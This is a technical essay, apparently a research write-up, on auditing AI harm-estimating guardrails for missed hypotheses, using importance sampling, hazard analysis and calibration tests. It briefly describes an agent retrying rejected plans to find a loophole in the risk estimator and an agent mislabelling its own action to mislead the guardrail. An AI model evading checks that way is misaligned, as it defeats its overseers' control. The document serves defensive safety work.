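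A guardrail cannot simply copy this, because the losses above the 95th percentile may be the ones it is meant to prevent. Limiting effort seems safer. For example, an auditor could use at most 5% of the checks on hypotheses to which the estimator has given, or would clearly give, a probability below one in a million. Variants of the same story would share that 5%, so changing the details would not allow more checks.

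Some extra attention to extremes is still sensible. *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* argues that someone who decides by imagining a few possible outcomes should imagine extreme ones more often than their probabilities warrant. In the server example, drawing hypotheses in proportion to posterior weight selects Refrigeration 4% of the time, while drawing them in proportion to weight × harm selects it about 96% of the time. But people also overestimate the probability of extreme events. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, explain this bias with a model in which people are more likely to simulate outcomes with extreme utilities. This is another reason to use harm only to choose which hypotheses to check, and to leave their probabilities to the estimator.

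### Misjudged stakes and later uses

A decision-weighted audit depends on an accurate account of the decision, including the threshold. With a 1% threshold, Refrigeration is the only one of the five server hypotheses whose omission changes the decision. If the designers later raise the threshold to 4%, the guardrail should accept the action, because the full estimate is 3.35%, and missing Refrigeration no longer affects the decision. But missing Unused raises the estimate to 8.2% and missing Backup raises it to 4.4%, so either omission leads to a needless refusal. An audit designed for the old threshold might have ignored both hypotheses.

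General accuracy avoids this dependence. Predictions are perfectly calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to guaranteeing, for every possible decision, that nobody who acts on the predictions could do better by consistently treating one probability as another. Loss-calibrated methods give up that generality. Vadera and colleagues criticize earlier versions because they must recompute the posterior whenever the utilities change, and Raeth and Ludwig's method needs a separate model for each decision-maker.

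This is a good reason not to tie an audit to a single threshold, but it doesn't justify treating all omissions alike. An auditor who spreads fifty checks evenly over a practically endless set of hypotheses would miss most gaps, including most of those that matter for later uses.

A compromise is to weight omissions by their effect on a range of decisions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) describes a similar standard for predictions, which requires accurate estimates of expected loss for every loss function and decision rule in a chosen class. An auditor could score omissions at several thresholds and under several assumptions about severity. In the server example, using thresholds of both 1% and 4% would pick out Refrigeration, Unused and Backup. This method would still miss omissions that matter only for a use nobody has considered.

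### Reserving a share for undirected search

Since predictions can be wrong and uses can change, an auditor could choose a fixed share of the checks at random. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 possible checks and time for 50. In the mixed audit, the auditor chooses 40 checks by their predicted effect on decisions and 10 at random from the rest.

| Auditor's predictions | Undirected audit | Fully directed audit | Mixed audit |
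|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.30 omissions found | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| No better than chance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Misleading | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The reserve gives a single audit only weak protection against misleading predictions. It reduces the findings by about a fifth when the predictions are accurate. When they are misleading, it doubles the findings, but the mixed audit still does much worse than the undirected one.

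Raeth and Ludwig found a stronger case for combining decision losses with general accuracy in training. When they trained a model only on decision losses in a synthetic task, it still led to good decisions, but its forecasts degenerated. Including general accuracy in the objective prevented this. The best balance depended on the task. Effects on the frost forecasts appeared with 10% to 20% of the weight on decisions, while improvements for strong winds needed roughly 50% to 70%. An audit is different from training, so these figures don't show how large the reserve should be.

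Undirected search also needs a source outside the generator. An auditor could choose random entries from the company's equipment inventory and ask how the action could affect each one. This search would depend less on what the generator or the auditor expects.

The main benefit of the reserve comes from keeping records over many audits. The ten undirected checks in a single audit will usually find nothing. But over 100 audits with misleading predictions, the 4,000 directed checks would find about four omissions and the 1,000 undirected checks about six. The undirected checks would therefore find omissions at six times the rate, which would give auditors good reason to change how they choose the directed ones.

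## How to direct an audit toward hypotheses that predict harm

Auditors can compare audits only if they follow the same steps each time. The procedure below combines the arithmetic of changed decisions with methods from accounting, election auditing and safety engineering. Nobody seems to have tried it on a guardrail.

1. Write down the harm event, the threshold and the guardrail's decision rule.
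2. Take a sample of actions that the guardrail accepted, with the hypotheses behind each estimate.
3. Rank the actions by how little missing weight would reverse the decision and by how much a wrong acceptance would cost.
4. Collect hypotheses that predict harm from sources independent of the generator.
5. Choose which of them to check, mostly in proportion to their likely weight × harm.
6. Run a *reinsertion test* on each one: add it to the generator's list, have the estimator weigh it, and recalculate the harm estimate.
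7. Record every result, including each changed decision and the loss from it.

The harm event is defined first because an auditor who could redefine harm later could make almost any omission look serious or trivial. In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of event very difficult but argue that it need not be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of it. Any mistake in the definition carries over to the audit. If the designers count only damage to the company's own equipment, spoiled medicines in a customer's warehouse do not count as harm, and adding Refrigeration changes nothing. The auditor should report that as a fault in the definition, not in the generator.

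The software also has to stay the same throughout the audit. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to AI tools that analyse hazards. The dangers it finds include unlogged model calls, governing rules that change between runs, and tampered descriptions that steer the analysis. Tampered descriptions matter here because the agent under review may write the description of its own action. If it calls the refrigeration server "an idle machine", it may mislead the auditor as well as the guardrail, so the auditor should take the description from system logs where possible.

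### Why accepted actions come first

Adding a hypothesis that predicts harm above the threshold cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance. The guardrail rejected the action because its estimate of harm was already above the threshold. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new hypothesis's prediction, so it is above the threshold too.

The two more cautious rules behave the same way. The weight-times-harm rule selects either the same hypothesis as before or the new one, and both predict harm above the threshold. Under the worst-case rule, the new hypothesis either enters the credible set, and its prediction is enough to reject the action, or stays out and leaves the set unchanged. These results assume that the other hypotheses keep their predicted harms and their weights relative to one another. Rejected actions still deserve a few checks, because a refusal can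 be needless or dangerous in itself.

An auditor should rank an action higher if the guardrail accepted it after rejecting similar versions, because an agent that keeps trying can find a loophole in the risk estimator. If the guardrail rejects nine versions of a plan and accepts the tenth, the tenth may be safer, or the generator may have missed its danger. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find such loopholes, but repeated attempts can find one even if the agent has not learned to look for them.

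### Ranking by missing weight and cost

The formula for the transitional missing mass gives the smallest omission that would reverse each acceptance. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of harm and the missing hypotheses predict a 90% chance. A missing mass of only about 0.11% would reverse the acceptance of a print server update whose estimated chance of harm is 0.9%. For moving the customer database, estimated at 0.01%, it would take about 1.1%.

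To estimate the expected loss, the auditor also needs a rough estimate of how often omissions of different sizes occur. Suppose that, for either action, there is a 5% chance that the generator has missed hypotheses with 0.5% of the weight and a 1% chance that it has missed 4%. As before, a successful action gains 1 unit and harm loses 100. The smaller omission would reverse only the print server decision, with a loss of about 0.35. The larger one would reverse both decisions, with a loss of about 3.5 for the print server and 2.6 for the database. Multiplying each loss by its chance gives the expected losses in the table.

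| Accepted action | Estimate | Missing mass needed | Expected loss, equal stakes | Expected loss, database stakes ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the print server | 0.9% | 0.11% | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Move the customer database | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.026 | 0.26 |

With equal stakes, the print server comes first. If moving the database saves 10 units and harm would lose 1,000, the 1% threshold is still right, but the database has five times the priority of the print server. If only the loss from harm rises to 1,000, the right threshold for the database falls to 0.1%, and a missing mass of about 0.1% is enough to make accepting the action a mistake.

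The auditor has to guess the chance of each omission until records from earlier audits are available. The guesses should be higher for unfamiliar kinds of action. A program can rank thousands of actions using the logged estimates and a rough cost for each.

### Where to find the missing hypotheses

The company's own incident records, including near misses, are usually the easiest source of hypotheses that predict harm. They describe hazards in enough detail for this, but they cover only past incidents, and there may be hardly any for an AI agent doing a new job.

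Structured hazard analysis can fill some of that gap. Engineers use HAZOP, which relies on guide words, and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) explains that STPA identifies more causes than traditional methods do, including many that involve no failure. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, then work back to the hazards that could produce them and the commands that could create those hazards. In the server example, the loss is spoiled medicine, the hazard is a warm warehouse and the command is "switch off". The analysts ask whether the hazard could arise if the agent gives the command, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. This can lead them to the cooling system even though the server, the agent and the refrigerators all work as designed.

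The two kinds of analysis can complement each other. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with SHARD to analyse a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. SHARD is a version of HAZOP for computer systems, with the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or someone misreading the state of the system, not from broken components. For the old server, "early" might suggest that the agent switches it off before its replacement has taken over the cooling. "Value" might suggest that a monitoring page shows the server as idle because it counts only web traffic.

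Stefanakos and colleagues add that SHARD depends on the analysts' imagination and on how closely the finished system matches the design they study. If a company's network diagram leaves out the warehouse, a team working from the diagram may overlook it, so someone should compare the diagram with the actual cables.

Language models could make this work cheap enough for routine audits. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. But a model that completes the steps correctly may still miss a connection that nobody has told it about.

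Domain experts may know about such connections. The auditor should ask the warehouse technicians for their own list of dangers before showing them the generator's, because people who see an incomplete list tend not to notice what is missing.

A second generator can help if it was trained on substantially different data. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point may only reproduce the same gaps. The auditor can also ask the generator to suppose that someone switched off the old server and harm followed, and to explain why, instead of asking what the server might be for. By Bayes' rule, a perfect generator would then propose each hypothesis in proportion to its weight × harm, not its weight alone, so Refrigeration would dominate the answers.

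A guardrail would have to make a similar search while it is running. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest doing this by sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature, which concentrates the samples on theories with high scores. An auditor can spend days on the search, while a guardrail may have only seconds.

### When a proposed danger is plausible enough

Sources that look for danger will also produce far-fetched hypotheses. The transitional missing mass gives a cut-off, since a hypothesis matters if it has enough weight to change the decision. For the old server, a hypothesis that predicts 80% harm needs a weight of about 1.1%. The auditor should apply the cut-off to the combined weight of all the hypotheses about a hazard, not to each one alone.

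The α-based credible set in the 2024 paper is another possible cut-off, but it applies the same standard of plausibility to every action. More data may not fix the overcaution caused by a small α. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories can fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, a theory might say that switching off servers has always been safe but will become disastrous next month. No past observation contradicts this theory, and a simplicity prior may not lower its weight enough.

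One way to test a story like this is to construct its opposite. If there is no more reason to expect a disaster next month from switching off the server than from leaving it on, the two hypotheses should have equal weight. They then roughly cancel under the 2026 rule, which compares the odds of harm with and without the action. The refrigeration hypothesis passes this test because there is an ordinary reason why switching off a cooling system would spoil medicine, and no comparable reason why leaving it on would.

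The hypothesis also has to describe a cause of the harm. "Switching off this server will cause harm" predicts harm with certainty, but its weight is just the probability of harm that the guardrail is meant to estimate. The estimator can compare a hypothesis like "This server runs the cooling in a medicine warehouse" with the evidence.

All of this relies on the estimator's weights, which may be wrong. Naming a danger can make people think it more probable, and an estimator trained on human text might have the same bias. To check for this, the auditor can add decoys, such as the claim that the server controls the lifts in a building that has none. If the estimator gives the decoys substantial weight, its weights for the real candidates are suspect. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and contradictions. For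 Refrigeration, the auditor could ask for the probability of the hypothesis in several wordings, and then for the probability that it is false. If the answers are 4% and 80%, at least one is wrong, because they should add up to 100%.

Tracing the cable is often the simplest way to settle the matter. Even if the cable leads nowhere, the guardrail was still wrong to omit the hypothesis, so the auditor should record the hypothesis's weight based on the original evidence as well as what the investigation finds.

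### Sampling in proportion to weight × harm

The sources may supply more hypotheses than the auditor can check carefully. If the auditor also wants to estimate how much harm they add up to, the choice of which to check has to be partly random.

Across the five server hypotheses, posterior weight times predicted harm adds up to 3.35%. An auditor could estimate this total by drawing hypotheses in proportion to posterior weight and averaging their predicted harm. The estimate is right on average, but even with 100 draws, its typical error is about 1.6 percentage points. *Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (2025) notes more generally that sampling from the plain posterior can be very inefficient for rare events.

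*Importance sampling* draws the most important cases more often and then corrects for having done so. If the auditor draws each hypothesis in proportion to weight × harm, Refrigeration has a 95.5% chance of coming up on each draw. Simply averaging the predicted harm of the drawn hypotheses would give about 76%, which is far too high because the auditor went looking for danger. Reweighting removes this inflation:

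Estimated total = average over the draws of (weight × harm) ÷ (chance of being drawn)

For Refrigeration, this is 3.2% ÷ 95.5%, or 3.35%. For Unused, it is 0.06% ÷ 1.8%, which is also 3.35%. Every possible draw gives the correct total, so the estimate has no variance. *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) proves that this holds whenever the quantity being averaged is never negative, as with a probability of harm. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) credits the optimal choice to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall.

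An auditor who could calculate these chances exactly would already know the total, so in practice the auditor has to use rough guesses of weight × harm. These guesses make the estimate less precise, but Llorente and Martino explain that it is still right on average as long as every hypothesis with some posterior weight has a chance of being drawn. Reweighting therefore cannot correct for a hypothesis that no source has proposed.

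The formula also requires the actual posterior weights, which the 2026 Predictor is supposed to supply. The 2025 design scores theories by prior × likelihood, which gives only their relative weights, so the auditor would have to estimate the total weight from the same sample. The best choice is then to draw each hypothesis in proportion to its weight × the difference between its predicted harm and the overall average. In the server example, this reduces Refrigeration's share of the draws to half. The other half goes to hypotheses that predict less harm than average, which the auditor needs to estimate Refrigeration's weight. With 100 draws, the typical error is about 0.6 points, still much less than 1.6.

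In either case, the auditor has to merge overlapping hypotheses before adding up their probabilities. "The server runs the warehouse cooling" and "the server keeps the medicines cold" may cover the same 4% of probability.

### What financial audits add

Financial auditors face a similar problem. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers a company with many recorded transactions, each of which takes a person considerable time to verify. The auditor wants to know what fraction of the total value is misstated. A transaction's share of the total value corresponds to a hypothesis's posterior weight, and the fraction of the transaction that is misstated corresponds to the harm that the hypothesis predicts. Sampling in proportion to the product of the two is again best.

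Since auditors don't know the errors in advance, Shekhar and colleagues test two substitutes. One samples transactions in proportion to their value alone. In simulations, it needed far fewer checks than uniform sampling, which on its own required checking every transaction. The other samples in proportion to the value multiplied by an AI system's prediction of the error. If every prediction is within 10% of the true error, the audit gathers evidence at least 83% as fast as the ideal one, by the paper's measure.

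But an AI system's accuracy on a new company's records is usually unknown. For that case, the paper describes a method that uses the predictions to correct the estimate instead of to guide sampling. The method measures how well the predictions match the audited results and stops using them if they don't. An auditor could treat a generator's own danger scores with the same caution.

Random selection also makes the results more convincing. Shekhar and colleagues imagine someone who knows every error and wants to convince an observer of the total while revealing as few as possible. If that person uses a fixed rule to pick which errors to reveal, the observer has reason to doubt the transactions that remain hidden. A developer that chooses which hypotheses to test on its own guardrail would face the same doubt.

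### A budget of 100 checks

Suppose the guardrail accepted 2,000 of the server agent's actions last month, and the auditor has time for 100 reinsertion tests. A program ranks the actions, and the auditor keeps the top 20. The sources supply about 50 hypotheses for each action, or 1,000 in total, and the auditor roughly scores each hypothesis by weight × harm × cost.

| Use | Checks |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses drawn from the 1,000 in proportion to their scores | 50 |
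| Hypotheses drawn from the 1,000 with equal chances | 10 |
| Groups of hypotheses about one hazard, and pairs of facts | 15 |
| Random items from the equipment inventory, each with a random accepted action | 20 |
| Rejected actions | 5 |

Of the random checks, the 10 equal-chance draws can reveal that the scores are wrong, and the 20 inventory checks can reveal a danger that none of the sources proposed.

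For the first 60 checks, the auditor can estimate the total expected harm that the 1,000 hypotheses would add. Suppose a hypothesis's score gives it a 2% chance on each of the 50 scored draws. Its average chance over all 60 draws is about 1.7%. If it comes up once and its weight × harm × cost turns out to be 3.2 units, it adds 3.2 ÷ 1.7% ÷ 60, or about 3.2 units, to the estimated total. (If it comes up twice, the auditor counts it twice and saves a check.)

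Suppose the auditor had given the same hypothesis a score of almost zero. It could then come up only in the equal-chance draws, and its average chance per draw would be about one in 6,000. If it did come up, it would add 320 units to the estimated total, because the 10 equal-chance draws cover only 1% of the pool and so it counts for about 100 similar hypotheses. This weighting is right on average, but a total that depends so heavily on one unexpected result is unreliable. The auditor would do better to rescore the pool and draw a new sample.

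Without the equal-chance draws, the audit would almost never draw such a hypothesis, and the total would be even more distorted if it did. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* describes a way to combine two sampling methods that limits this risk. For large samples, the variance is at most twice that of the better method alone. An auditor who doesn't know how good the scores are may therefore want more equal-chance draws than the 10 in this budget.

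The auditor should leave the hand-picked checks out of this calculation because they aren't a random sample. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a similar mixture in "targeted" election auditing, where officials deliberately choose some batches of ballots. They can still reach valid conclusions by treating the errors they have already found as known and using later samples to judge the rest. The paper also notes that errors in elections and accounts are usually zero or small but occasionally large, which can make simple statistical models very inaccurate. Omissions probably follow the same pattern, so simple models could be very inaccurate for them too.

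### When to stop

For a single action, the auditor can stop when the remaining hypotheses could not change the decision even if all of them predicted certain harm. Suppose the estimate for an action is 0.16% and the unchecked hypotheses have a combined weight of at most 0.5%. Checking them could raise the estimate to no more than about 0.66%, so the auditor can skip them if that increase would not change the decision. Shekhar and colleagues describe the same rule for an auditor who wants complete certainty. That auditor checks the largest transactions first and stops when the rest add up to less than the tolerated error. The rule requires a reliable upper limit on the unchecked weight, which a rough score may not provide.

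The auditor could decide before the audit to use all 100 checks. If a check changes a decision, the company suspends the action, or looks for damage if the action has already happened. The auditor then adds checks for other hypotheses about the same hazard and for other accepted actions that it could affect.

Stopping early because the results look good is risky, since an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who looks at the results after every check has many chances to see a misleadingly low total. Shekhar and colleagues avoid this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them excludes the true value. The auditor could then stop as soon as the upper end of the interval for the omitted harm falls below a limit set in advance.

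If the auditor completes the budget without a finding, and so all 20 inventory checks are clean, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such checks would reveal a decision-changing omission. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 clean checks. Even then, the result would apply only to last month's actions and the equipment in the inventory, and only if the estimator can recognize a danger when someone names it.

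In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on testing their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. A search that finds none cannot confirm the claim without further argument, though finding many would refute it. Similarly, 100 clean checks can justify ending this month's audit but not raising the guardrail's threshold.

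## Testing for underestimated risk when the right answer is known

An audit of real actions can show that a generator missed particular hypotheses, but not what share of the danger it missed, because nobody has the full list. Testers can instead build cases in which they know every hypothesis, or at least the one that matters, and measure how far the guardrail's estimate is from the right one. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a generator's omissions and their effect on harm estimates, but researchers have built most of the parts for other purposes.

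### Scoring an estimate against the exact one

The *signed error* compares the guardrail's estimate, p_R, with the exact estimate from all the hypotheses, p, in log-odds:

signed error = ln[p_R / (1 − p_R)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

A negative signed error means the estimate is too low. When Refrigeration is missing from the server example, the estimate falls from 3.35% to 0.16%. The signed error is −3.1, which means the estimated odds of harm are about 22 times too low. A fall from 50% to 46.8% is the same size in percentage points (3.2), but it would rarely matter, and its signed error is only −0.13.

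*Harm-weighted recall* is the sum of weight × harm over the hypotheses the generator proposed, divided by the same sum over all the hypotheses. The table gives both scores for every case in which the generator omits exactly one hypothesis.

| Missing hypothesis | Weight kept | Harm-weighted recall | Signed error | Decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 40% | 98.2% | +0.95 | No |
| Backup | 75% | 98.5% | +0.28 | No |
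| Reports | 90% | 98.8% | +0.10 | No |
| Refrigeration | 96% | 4.5% | −3.10 | Yes |
| Disconnected | 99% | 100% | +0.01 | No |

Judged by the weight it keeps, a generator that misses Refrigeration looks much better than one that misses Backup (96% against 75%). Harm-weighted recall reverses the order, with 4.5% against 98.5%. Under the averaging rule, the two columns also determine the estimate:

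p_R = p × (harm-weighted recall ÷ weight kept)

So the estimate is too low whenever harm-weighted recall is lower than the share of weight kept.

The *decision-change rate* is the share of accepted actions that the guardrail would have rejected if it had considered the full set of hypotheses. If it accepts 500 test actions and would have rejected 10 of them with the full set, the rate is 2%. Testers should also report the average loss.

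The median of the five signed errors in the table is +0.10, which suggests that omissions make the guardrail slightly too cautious, but the mean is −0.35 because of Refrigeration. If the remaining hypotheses all predict zero harm, the error is minus infinity, so testers need to set a lowest permitted estimate, such as one in a million. A guardrail is more likely to accept an action when its estimate happens to be too low, so errors among accepted actions will tend to be negative even if the generator has no downward bias. Testers should therefore measure bias over all the proposed actions and calculate the decision-change rate only over the accepted ones.

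### Worlds small enough to list every hypothesis

The exact estimate is easiest to get in an artificial world with a short list of possible explanations. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built such puzzles for language models in *HypoSpace*. In one, the model learns which parts of a network react when someone disturbs a given part, and must propose every causal graph that would produce those reactions. In versions with 160 valid graphs, every graph that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed was valid, but the models found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the valid ones. In a puzzle about stacked blocks with 125 valid answers, they found 75%, 65% and 79%. Today's models are much stronger and may find more, but they could still miss explanations in larger worlds.

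HypoSpace counts all valid hypotheses equally and doesn't include harm, but a tester could add it. The proposed action could be disturbing a part of the network that nobody has disturbed yet, and harm could mean that this makes a critical part fail. Suppose the 160 graphs are equally probable, and eight predict harm with certainty while the rest predict none. The exact risk estimate is 5%. A generator that finds 114 of the graphs, or 71%, would estimate 7% if it found all eight that predict harm, and zero if it found none of them.

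If the generator missed graphs at random, the chance of missing all eight would be about 3 in 100,000. But the misses in HypoSpace weren't random. In the hardest puzzles, which were about rules for how genes combine, none of the seven models found a single valid rule with more than three logical operators. Tripling the number of samples didn't reliably help. When Chen and colleagues asked for rules of each complexity in turn, four of the models found some of the complex ones, but the best found only 17% of them. If harm tends to require a long chain of causes, a generator with this bias toward simple explanations could miss every harmful graph and still have a respectable recovery rate.

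Auditors can also use small worlds to test the estimator. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares trained networks with the exact Bayesian answer in tasks such as linear regression, where a formula gives that answer. Auditors could make the same comparison for a Scientist AI's direct answers, which it gives without listing any hypotheses.

### Withholding a known hazard

Realistic cases have too many hypotheses to list, but a tester can still know about one important hazard and keep it from the generator. For the server, the tester could put together a file of network logs, power records and an invoice from a refrigeration contractor, none of which state what the server does. The generator proposes hypotheses from the file, and the tester checks whether Refrigeration is among them.

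The file has to contain enough evidence to make the hazard plausible, because otherwise omitting the hazard may be reasonable. One check is to give the same file to a refrigeration engineer who doesn't know the answer. Another is to rerun the test without the invoice. If the generator still proposes Refrigeration just as often, it may be producing a standard list of hazards, which will miss any hazard that isn't standard.

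The benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) is probably the largest test of this kind. It hides 351 causal mechanisms in 15 artificial datasets about subjects such as health and finance, and AI systems have to find them without knowing which variables matter or how many mechanisms there are. The best system recovered 51% of them, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, recovered 39%.

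The best system failed to find the relevant variable in 31% of its 172 misses. In the other 69%, it found the variable but got the form of the relationship or the size of the effect wrong. A guardrail could tolerate some of those mistakes. The benchmark requires the size of an effect to be within 10% of the truth, but if the generator proposed Refrigeration with a predicted harm of 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 2.55% and the guardrail would still reject. Getting the form wrong can be worse. A generator may propose that the server affects the warehouse temperature but miss that this happens only in summer, when the second cooling unit can't keep the warehouse cold enough on its own.

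For other reasons, 51% may be too optimistic as a guide to guardrails. Each dataset had at least a million rows in which the hidden mechanisms had already affected the outcome, but the worst hazards may never have happened. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, also suggested which mechanisms to hide, so the benchmark is unlikely to contain hazards that language models don't think of.

Real discoveries avoid that second problem. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025) separates biomedical findings published before 2023 from those published after 2024, and tests whether models can find the later ones. *Before the Action* (2026) takes 988 cases from human-written documents, limits each to what was known before the conclusion was reached, and hides the hypothesis and its evidence. Testers could do the same with reports of accidents that happened after the generator's training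 data ended. They would have to rewrite the facts as well as remove the conclusion, because investigators who know the cause mention the details that point to it.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compares doctors and language models by the share of dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses they include in their lists of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. This measure is close to harm-weighted recall, except that it counts every cannot-miss diagnosis equally, however probable it is. The researchers excluded two cases because they couldn't identify the cannot-miss diagnoses, which suggests that even specialists may struggle to agree on a reference list for servers.

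### Putting the hazard back

If the generator misses a withheld hazard, the tester runs the reinsertion test next. When the exact answer is known, the tester can see how much each part of the system contributes to the error.

Suppose the tester adds Refrigeration to the server example, but the estimator gives it a weight of 1% instead of 4%. The estimate rises from 0.16% to 0.95%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the guardrail still accepts. An auditor without the exact answer would record an omission that didn't change the decision. The tester knows the estimate should be 3.35% and can attribute −1.82 of the signed error of −3.10 to the generator and −1.28 to the estimator. Repairing the generator alone wouldn't stop this guardrail from switching off the cooling.

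The tester can also check for double counting by adding a reworded copy of a hypothesis already on the list. With all five server hypotheses present, adding a second version of Refrigeration should leave the estimate at 3.35%. If the system treats the copy as a separate possibility with its own 4%, the estimate rises to 6.3%. In that case, double counting may also explain some of the increases in the other reinsertion tests.

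### The exploding bandit

The explosion simulation in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues is a small world designed to include harm. The agent has ten options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. It can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

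There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists. Each is a theory with the same prior. The agent updates the theories' weights after every reward and favours arms with high expected rewards, though it sometimes picks others. A reward above a set limit causes an explosion. Bengio and colleagues set this limit at about the average reward expected from the best arm, so an agent that pursues reward tends to choose dangerous arms. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

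The experiment used 10,000 episodes to compare the averaging rule, the weight-times-harm rule and the worst-case rule with a "cheating" guardrail that was given the true theory.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost none with a strict threshold, many at 10% | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averaging | None with a strict threshold, many with a looser one | Generally lower than with cheating |
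| Weight-times-harm | Few | Low |
| Worst-case, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Worst-case, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Worst-case, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions start to reduce it |

In a further 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or explosions, so that the researchers could compare the worst-case rule's estimates with the true probabilities. For a large α, as described earlier, the estimates were too high more often than the theory guaranteed, yet usually too low for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding. The guarantee was easy to exceed because, with 1,024 equally probable theories, the guaranteed frequency is 1 − 1,024α, which reaches zero when α is about 0.1%. A tester who looked only at the overall frequency would have missed the underestimates for the 50% arms, which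 were the most important failure.

The worst-case rule is meant to give an upper bound on the true probability of harm, so it is fair to compare its estimates with that probability. The averaging rule's estimate can be below the true probability and still be correct given the evidence. If the old server runs the cooling, for example, the true probability of harm is 80%, but the correct estimate is still 3.35%. Even a perfect Bayesian average will look too low on any group of actions chosen for their high true risk. Testers of an averaging guardrail should therefore compare its estimates with the exact average over all the theories.

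Every guardrail in the experiment had access to all 1,024 theories. A large α deliberately excludes most of them from the credible set, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a generator fails to propose some of them. To test this with a small change, a tester could delete the 176 theories in which at least seven features add to the reward, because more such features mean higher rewards and a greater chance of an explosion. A second run could delete 176 theories at random. Both runs would lose 17% of the prior weight, so any difference in explosions would show how much it matters which theories are missing.

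### Checking a posterior by simulation

Many scientists now train neural networks to work backwards from observations to their causes. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, use the example of a ball that is thrown with a fixed force and lands 13 metres away. Either a low throw or a high one could explain the distance, and a good network should report both. The network is easy to test because the tester can choose an angle, simulate the throw and check whether the network's answer allows for that angle.

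*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) turns this idea into a standard procedure. The tester draws a true value from the prior and simulates data from it. The tester then takes, say, 99 samples from the network's posterior and counts how many are below the true value. If the posterior is right, each count from 0 to 99 will come up about equally often over many repetitions.

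A related test measures *expected coverage*, which is how often the network's credible region (for example, its 95% region) contains the true value. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the main methods on seven problems, from queues to gravitational waves. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning that its regions contained the true value less often than they should. Running more simulations didn't always fix this. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently improved coverage, but the average could still be overconfident. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports that a newer method is well calibrated on most tasks but clearly overconfident on one where the data included 92 irrelevant measurements. Server logs often contain irrelevant data too.

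Hermans and colleagues note that expected coverage is an average, so it guarantees nothing about a single posterior. In the server example, a generator can pass the test while missing a danger completely. Suppose a tester simulates many servers with the same evidence, and the five hypotheses are true as often as their weights imply. The generator never proposes Refrigeration, so it gives Unused 62.5%, Backup 26%, Reports 10.4% and Disconnected 1%. Its 95% region consists of the first three hypotheses, and one of them is true for exactly 95% of the servers, so the generator passes. It also passes at every lower multiple of 5%. It fails at 99%, where the region contains the truth only 96% of the time, but Hermans and colleagues tested levels only up to 95%.

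Simulation-based calibration can work better if the tester chooses the right quantity to compare. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that this choice determines which errors the check can detect. For a guardrail, the natural choice is predicted harm. The tester compares the harm predicted by the true hypothesis with the harm predicted by each of the 99 samples, and breaks ties at random. The true hypothesis should rank highest in 1% of the simulations. When Refrigeration is missing, it ranks highest in about 5%.

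A hazard with a weight of one in a thousand would still probably go undetected. Leaving it out raises the expected number only from 10 to 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 99 samples per simulation, detecting that difference would take roughly 40,000 simulations. Simulating 100 servers for which the rare hazard is true, and checking whether the generator ever proposes it, takes much less computation. The tester can then multiply the miss rate by the hazard's weight.

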